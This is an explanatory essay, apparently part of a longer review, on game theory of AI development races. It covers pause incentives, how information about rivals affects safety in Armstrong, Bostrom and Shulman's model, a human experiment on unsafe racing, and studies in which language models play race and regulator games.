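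Companies could want a joint pause even if AI were perfectly safe. In the earlier example with a prize of 10, two developers who make the same choice expect 5 each, while a lone racer expects 8 and its rival 2. If there is no danger but racing costs 2 in extra training spending, the payoffs become T = 6, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2, which is again a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would like an agreement to stop, because each would save money without losing market share, but their customers would wait longer for better models and get nothing in return.

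The saving is a realistic motive. According to The Tribune, returns on investment have not justified the vast amounts of cash each training cycle requires. A pause in training also needn't interrupt sales. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading.

A pause can protect the public and raise profits at once, so none of this proves that the danger is invented. We can't tell from the companies' payoffs alone which effect matters more, because that depends on the public's payoff, which the table leaves out. Amodei has asked for a waiting period set by Congress and, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, opposes broad federal preemption of other AI laws. Both positions count somewhat against the charge of pre-empting regulation. A legal rule would also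 remove the need for a private agreement between competitors. It would still spare them the cost of racing each other, so they might welcome it either to protect the public or to raise profits.

### What a pause reveals about payoffs

A pause shows only that pausing looked better to a company than racing at the time. Several different games fit that observation, which makes it hard to infer the company's payoffs from its conduct, as observers often try to do. The next table starts from the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 7.2, 5, 4 and 1.8, and lists four reasons a developer might pause anyway.

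| Reason for pausing | Change to the payoffs | T, R, P, S | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Racing brings expected lawsuits costing 3 | 4.2, 5, 1, 1.8 | Stays paused |
| Reputation | Pausing attracts customers and staff worth 3 | 7.2, 8, 4, 4.8 | Stays paused |
| Fear of accidents | Racing is far more dangerous than assumed | 4, 5, 0.5, 1 | Stays paused |
| Expected reciprocity | None, but the rival is expected to match | 7.2, 5, 4, 1.8 | Races too |

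The four developers behave identically until the rival moves. They would also respond to different policies. Limiting companies' liability would end the first pause but not the third, while evidence that the technology was safe would end the third but not the first.

Even a developer's response to a rival's release can mislead observers about its motives. A developer with a milder fear of accidents could be in a stag hunt, where it would pause if its rival paused and race if its rival raced. It would then behave just like the developer that hoped for reciprocity. Racing is equally ambiguous, since a developer in a stag hunt may race only because it distrusts its rival.

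Anthropic's delay could fit most of these explanations. The company said it wanted to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. Better security protects the public from stolen models, but it also protects a commercial asset. Reputation may matter as well. Amodei describes a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, then asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic. He says those other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterwards. If he is right, going first raises the payoff for restraint, both for Anthropic and for whoever follows. As thezvi points out, Anthropic must also stay near the front for this to work, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence too.

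The size of a sacrifice is some evidence of a company's motives. Suppose a good reputation is worth 3. A delay that loses the company 2 is worthwhile whether or not it cares about accidents, so the delay doesn't distinguish a careful company from an indifferent one. If the delay loses it 5, waiting makes sense only if the company has some further reason to do so. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines, and infers that investors didn't see it as a cost. The post concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the essay. By Amodei's account, Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. That would be a stronger signal if outsiders could check how large the lead had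 been.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

The models so far have assumed that each developer knows its own position and its rival's. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) study what happens when developers lack this information. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chances by choosing a lower safety level. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

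A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. Teams don't mind who wins when e = 0, but a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1. When μ is large, skill decides the race and skimping on safety helps little.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three levels of information. The percentages below are the probabilities of a disaster, calculated from their formulas.

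| Teams | Enmity e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, the teams know nothing, and each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by 0.1 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.05 but adds 0.1 to the risk in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel when s is 1, so both teams stay fully safe.

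A team that knows its own capability takes fewer precautions if it is weak. It would rarely win with full precautions, so it has little to lose by cutting them, and doing so might let it win. In the first row, a team with a capability of x chooses a safety level of x/2, so if a team with a capability of 0.5 wins, its AI has a 75 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

When everyone knows everything, the risk depends on the leader's margin Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must accept a safety level below s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore deter it only if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which means

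s ≤ Δ/e.

When enmity (e) is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6 with the same lead. Lower enmity reduces the danger because a rival that is less bothered by losing will take fewer risks to win.

In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know more. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to that condition, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers today can measure their own models, so comparing the last two columns is more relevant. In those columns, knowing the rival's capability as well raises the risk when enmity is high, but can lower it when enmity and μ are both low, as in the last row.

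Adding teams generally raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At e = 1 and μ = 8, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 1.6 per cent.

The effect also varies widely between races. In the first row, revealing the rival's capability raises the average risk from 33 to 42 per cent, but it makes the race safer when the loser has less than half the winner's capability, which happens half the time. If the lead exceeds 1, as it does in a quarter of all races in this row, the leader takes full precautions. If the lead is 0.1, the risk is 90 per cent.

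Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study these two opposing effects in a model of states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover a wide gap and harder when they discover a narrow one. The model also varies how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the best score always wins, however narrow the margin, so it describes the most decisive kind of race. The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues gave a similar result, since a mutual pause was easier to sustain when luck played a larger role.

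Hostility and distance also matter in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable and highly hostile laggard may use it before catching up.

Secrecy is therefore sometimes safer than openness during a race, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep what they know secret when enmity or the importance of skill is high. They also warn that secrecy can undermine trust, making it harder for the teams to agree to stop racing. Independent reviewers inside AI companies could help build that trust by reporting on safety precautions. But if they also revealed that two hostile rivals were nearly level, both rivals would probably cut corners on safety, judging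 by the model.

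## Experiments with people and language models playing the race

The race models assume that each team works out its best response to its rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. Other researchers have since had language models play the same game.

### A race for £2

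Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing another participant's company for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe (one step forward) or Unsafe (1.5 steps), with the same single-round payoffs as in the earlier race models. Players could see both sides' progress and their rival's last move.

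The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

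The table shows the average payoffs for someone who always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe, using the letters from the two-by-two games. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to play Safe before Safe becomes the better choice.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Chance of a safe rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | Safe is never better |
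| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% |

If people reasoned this way, they should play much more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick them to fit the data. One hypothesis was that a higher risk would make people play more safely. But from the second round on, participants played Unsafe about equally often at both risk levels, 55.8 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time at 90 per cent. Another hypothesis was that people's general attitude to risk would influence how often they played Unsafe. Each participant chose one of six gambles before the race as a measure of this attitude, and the choice did not predict their behaviour in the race.

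These data can't rule out a small effect of the higher risk. The reported test statistics suggest that the true difference could be about six percentage points in either direction, and possibly more because paired players influence each other. The gap in risk between the two treatments was also less visible to players than the maximum figures suggest, since each unsafe move in a nine-round race adds 6.7 percentage points of risk in one treatment and 10 in the other.

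When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, people played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, more often than when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The differences from both treatments are statistically significant in simple comparisons, but the differences between treatments are not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference. The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing the first results, and recruited different people for it. South Africans made up 69 per cent of this group, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent treatment.

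The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. They left out the first round because it has no previous move. The next table gives the results of three regressions. A positive coefficient means that the factor is associated with more unsafe play, and a p-value below 0.05 is the usual standard for statistical significance.

| Factor | Without interactions | With interactions | Preregistered model |
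|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step of lead over the rival | 0.065 (p > 0.1) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.207 (p < 0.1) | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | Not included |
| Own last move was Unsafe | 0.007 (p > 0.1) | −0.193 (p > 0.1) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |

The rival's last move has the most consistent effect. A coefficient of 0.832 means that a player's odds of playing Unsafe are 2.3 times as high after the rival plays Unsafe, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The effect is positive in every regression, but it is smaller and narrowly misses significance in the preregistered model, which allows some pairs to play Unsafe more than others throughout. Part of the association may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions to the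 last move.

The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the regression without interaction terms, players who were ahead played no more safely than those who were behind. With interaction terms, the effect of a lead depends on what both players did in the previous round, and the coefficient of −0.296 applies only if both had played Safe. When the regression leaves out the player's first move, that coefficient becomes −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). If both had just played Unsafe, the coefficients add up to about +0.2, so being ahead was then associated with more unsafe play.

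The effect of race position is hard to measure in these data because unsafe moves put players ahead. People who tend to play Unsafe will often be in the lead, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of position from players' tendency to play Unsafe.

Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later. This tendency is statistically significant only in the regression that leaves out the previous round's moves and the race position (0.291, p < 0.05). Even the fullest regression explains little of the variation in people's choices.

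### What the fitted model adds

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with the three plans from the earlier race models and a fourth that starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival.

In the model, always playing Safe is a mistake because a rival can play Unsafe once to move half a step ahead, then play Safe to the end. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this gives the rival a 10 per cent chance of a setback and an average payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

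Losers in this game can't suffer a setback, so a player can score more by losing than by winning. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among the four plans is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player with this plan stays half a step behind and gets 16.6 on average, while the rival wins but gets only 11.8. In a real race, a developer that loses could still suffer from the winner's accident.

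With strong selection, where players nearly always copy a plan that earns more, the model fits people badly. In a reconstruction by Pham and colleagues, it predicts unsafe play at rates of 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent at the three risk levels. In the version that fits best, selection is so weak that a player who sees another plan earning 50 points more has only a 62 per cent chance of copying it. This version reproduces the general pattern across the treatments, but only by making people respond very little to payoffs. With just three treatments to match, the fit is weak evidence that people follow these four plans. The model is more useful for showing that a plan of starting aggressively and then copying can survive in a race.

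### Policies that only raise the violator's risk

Some policies, such as larger fines and stricter liability, make unsafe development riskier for the developer without changing anything else about the race. In the earlier models of short races, a penalty worked only if it affected the prize or the speed of development. The setback in this experiment could wipe out the whole prize, yet raising its maximum probability from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference.

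A regulator should therefore not assume that a penalty that works in theory will change behaviour in a race, especially if the risk to violators is already high. If people respond mainly to their rivals, a policy that lets developers see and rely on each other's restraint might achieve more. The experiment didn't test such a policy, and its evidence on the effect of rivals' moves is only correlational.

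The result also doesn't show that fines are useless. In the Leipzig inspection experiments, a higher penalty reduced theft by about 21 percentage points. Those participants weren't racing anyone. A thief could also lose points in any round, whereas a racer faced only one random draw, at the end, and only after winning or tying.

As in Leipzig, the participants played for small sums. They may have treated a setback as bad luck in a game, whereas a company's board would study the risk for longer and have far more to lose. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

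The setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment doesn't show how people would act if their choices could cause a catastrophe for everyone. They might take more care out of concern for others, or less because playing Safe would no longer protect them from a reckless rival.

### Seven language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the human experiment, published a version of it with language models. Seven models each played the two-player race against copies of themselves, giving 60 individual records per model. The table shows how often the models and the human participants played Unsafe. The first column covers the first five rounds. The other columns cover the whole race, except that the human figures by risk level leave out the first round.

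| Player | First five rounds | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Nearly always | – | Almost never |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 56% | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

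All three Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, and Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply. Its average of 33 per cent suggests that it also played mostly Safe when the risk was 60 per cent. That would match the simple payoff table, in which mutual safety is an equilibrium at 60 and 90 per cent risk but not at 10.

GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed with the risk. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, always playing Unsafe against a safe rival earns 109 points and always playing Safe earns 59, but GPT-5-nano still chose Safe almost nine times in ten. It may have been responding to the word "safe" more than to the payoffs.

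GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it didn't play like a person. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the first five rounds of each record into groups with similar moves and positions. The program found 11 patterns, and people used all of them. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of the patterns, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fitted one of only three.

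The researchers also trained a separate statistical model to predict each population's next move. The rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight in predicting people's choices and 7 per cent in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. Of the seven language models, only Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people, at 51 per cent. The predictions were only slightly better than guessing for GPT-5.4-nano and not much better for people, so these weights are rough.

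A sentence in the prompt about the company executive's attitude to risk had a much larger effect on unsafe play than the risk itself. Five of the seven models received these descriptions, and in those five, changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, the measured willingness to gamble had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). Such a description works as an instruction, so the results don't show what a person with that attitude would do.

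Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither language model became steadily less safe as the group grew, although the race models of Han and colleagues predict more unsafe play in larger groups. This is a weak test of the prediction, because adding players also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt, and each combination of language model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

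In these larger races, GPT-5-nano seemed to show the effect of falling behind, playing Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. But when the prompts described a bold executive, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that players were in the lead because they had already made many unsafe moves, the same problem that affects the human data.

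### Recalling the rules without following the game

A language model can name a permitted action in every round without understanding the game. The human participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing. Pham and colleagues wrote 41 test questions for language models and collected 685 answers, but only from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that isn't one of the seven in the table.

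| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final score | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

A player with these results gets the rules right but often makes mistakes about who is ahead and what each choice is worth, so we can't infer from its moves how it weighs speed against risk. Giving the player the result of the arithmetic raised its overall accuracy from 52 to 76 per cent.

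The same model's choices also changed when the researchers presented the game differently without changing its rules. When they added a card listing the immediate consequences of each move, unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the margins of error overlap. In another test, they told the game through eight different stories. Qwen never played Unsafe in the story about technology, at any risk level, but played it in up to about a third of its moves in other stories.

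Another test replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different play from a neutral description when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. A player that understood the game would play the same way whichever letter meant Safe. The test was flawed because the letters' meanings alternated between repetitions of the race instead of varying independently. Qwen also failed the comprehension questions for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5 per cent of the time.

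The seven other models may still have understood the race. Claude Opus 5 may well track it correctly, but the study didn't ask it the 41 questions. The study's results are therefore better evidence of how the models respond to particular prompts than of how they would run an AI company.

### Language models as users, developers and regulators

In an earlier study, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the three-role game of users, developers and regulators, with the same model taking all three roles in each game. They varied the cost of enforcement, the reward for catching a violator and the harm from unsafe systems. In some games, users could make their trust depend on the regulator's record.

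Conditional trust had opposite effects with the two models. In single-round games, users played by GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt AI when they couldn't take the regulator's record into account. When they could, users tended to trust, developers to comply and regulators to enforce the rules. With Mistral Large, conditional trust led users to refuse to trust, developers to break the rules and regulators not to enforce them.

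Repeating the game for ten rounds changed the results again. The developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first but less over time. Mistral Large's cooperation fell at first and then recovered. Assigning a personality to one of the players, such as a strict regulator or a risk-averse user, mostly led both models to the outcome with no trust, compliance or enforcement.

Some choices seemed inconsistent with the stated payoffs. In the single-round games where users trusted unconditionally, Mistral Large's regulators tended to enforce even when enforcement cost 5. With a trusting user and a compliant developer, a regulator then gets −1 by enforcing and 4 by not enforcing. Mistral Large may have misread the payoffs, or its choices may have reflected norms about how a regulator should act. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that training data about real users and regulators influenced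 the models, and leave this question for later work.

Both models are now old, and there seems to be no published replication with newer ones. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by many of the same researchers, adds the media as a fourth player but doesn't independently test the earlier results. The 2025 study is best read as a record of how two models behaved, and their disagreement is a reason not to base advice to regulators on either.

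### Checking a simulated player

Researchers have found similar problems in other games. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku played a bluffing game under three descriptions with the same incentives. The wording greatly changed how often they bluffed, and the effect differed between the models. An earlier version of the paper reported no bluffing under some descriptions because of an error in the analysis, so researchers also need to check the software around a model.

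The names of the actions can affect the results. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) had people and models play several games, including an inspection game. It relabelled the options in another of these games because models may pick "1" more often than "2" or "3" whatever the payoffs. A simple way to detect this bias is to swap the labels between actions and repeat the game.

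If the aim is to learn about people, the model must also behave as they do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) catalogues how published studies have checked this. In one, researchers simulated small-scale societies and compared average offers in bargaining games with those that ethnographers had recorded. Comparing averages isn't enough, because in the race GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average while responding to different things than people did.

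*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes a standard test of how a game's wording affects a language model's choices. The model would play each game as a bare payoff table, a neutral story, a cooperative story and a competitive story, and also with an assigned role and with arbitrary labels. A program would translate each answer back into the original action and reject any answer that didn't clearly name an action. The first analysis reuses 7,200 published decisions, and the researchers have not yet reported running the full test.
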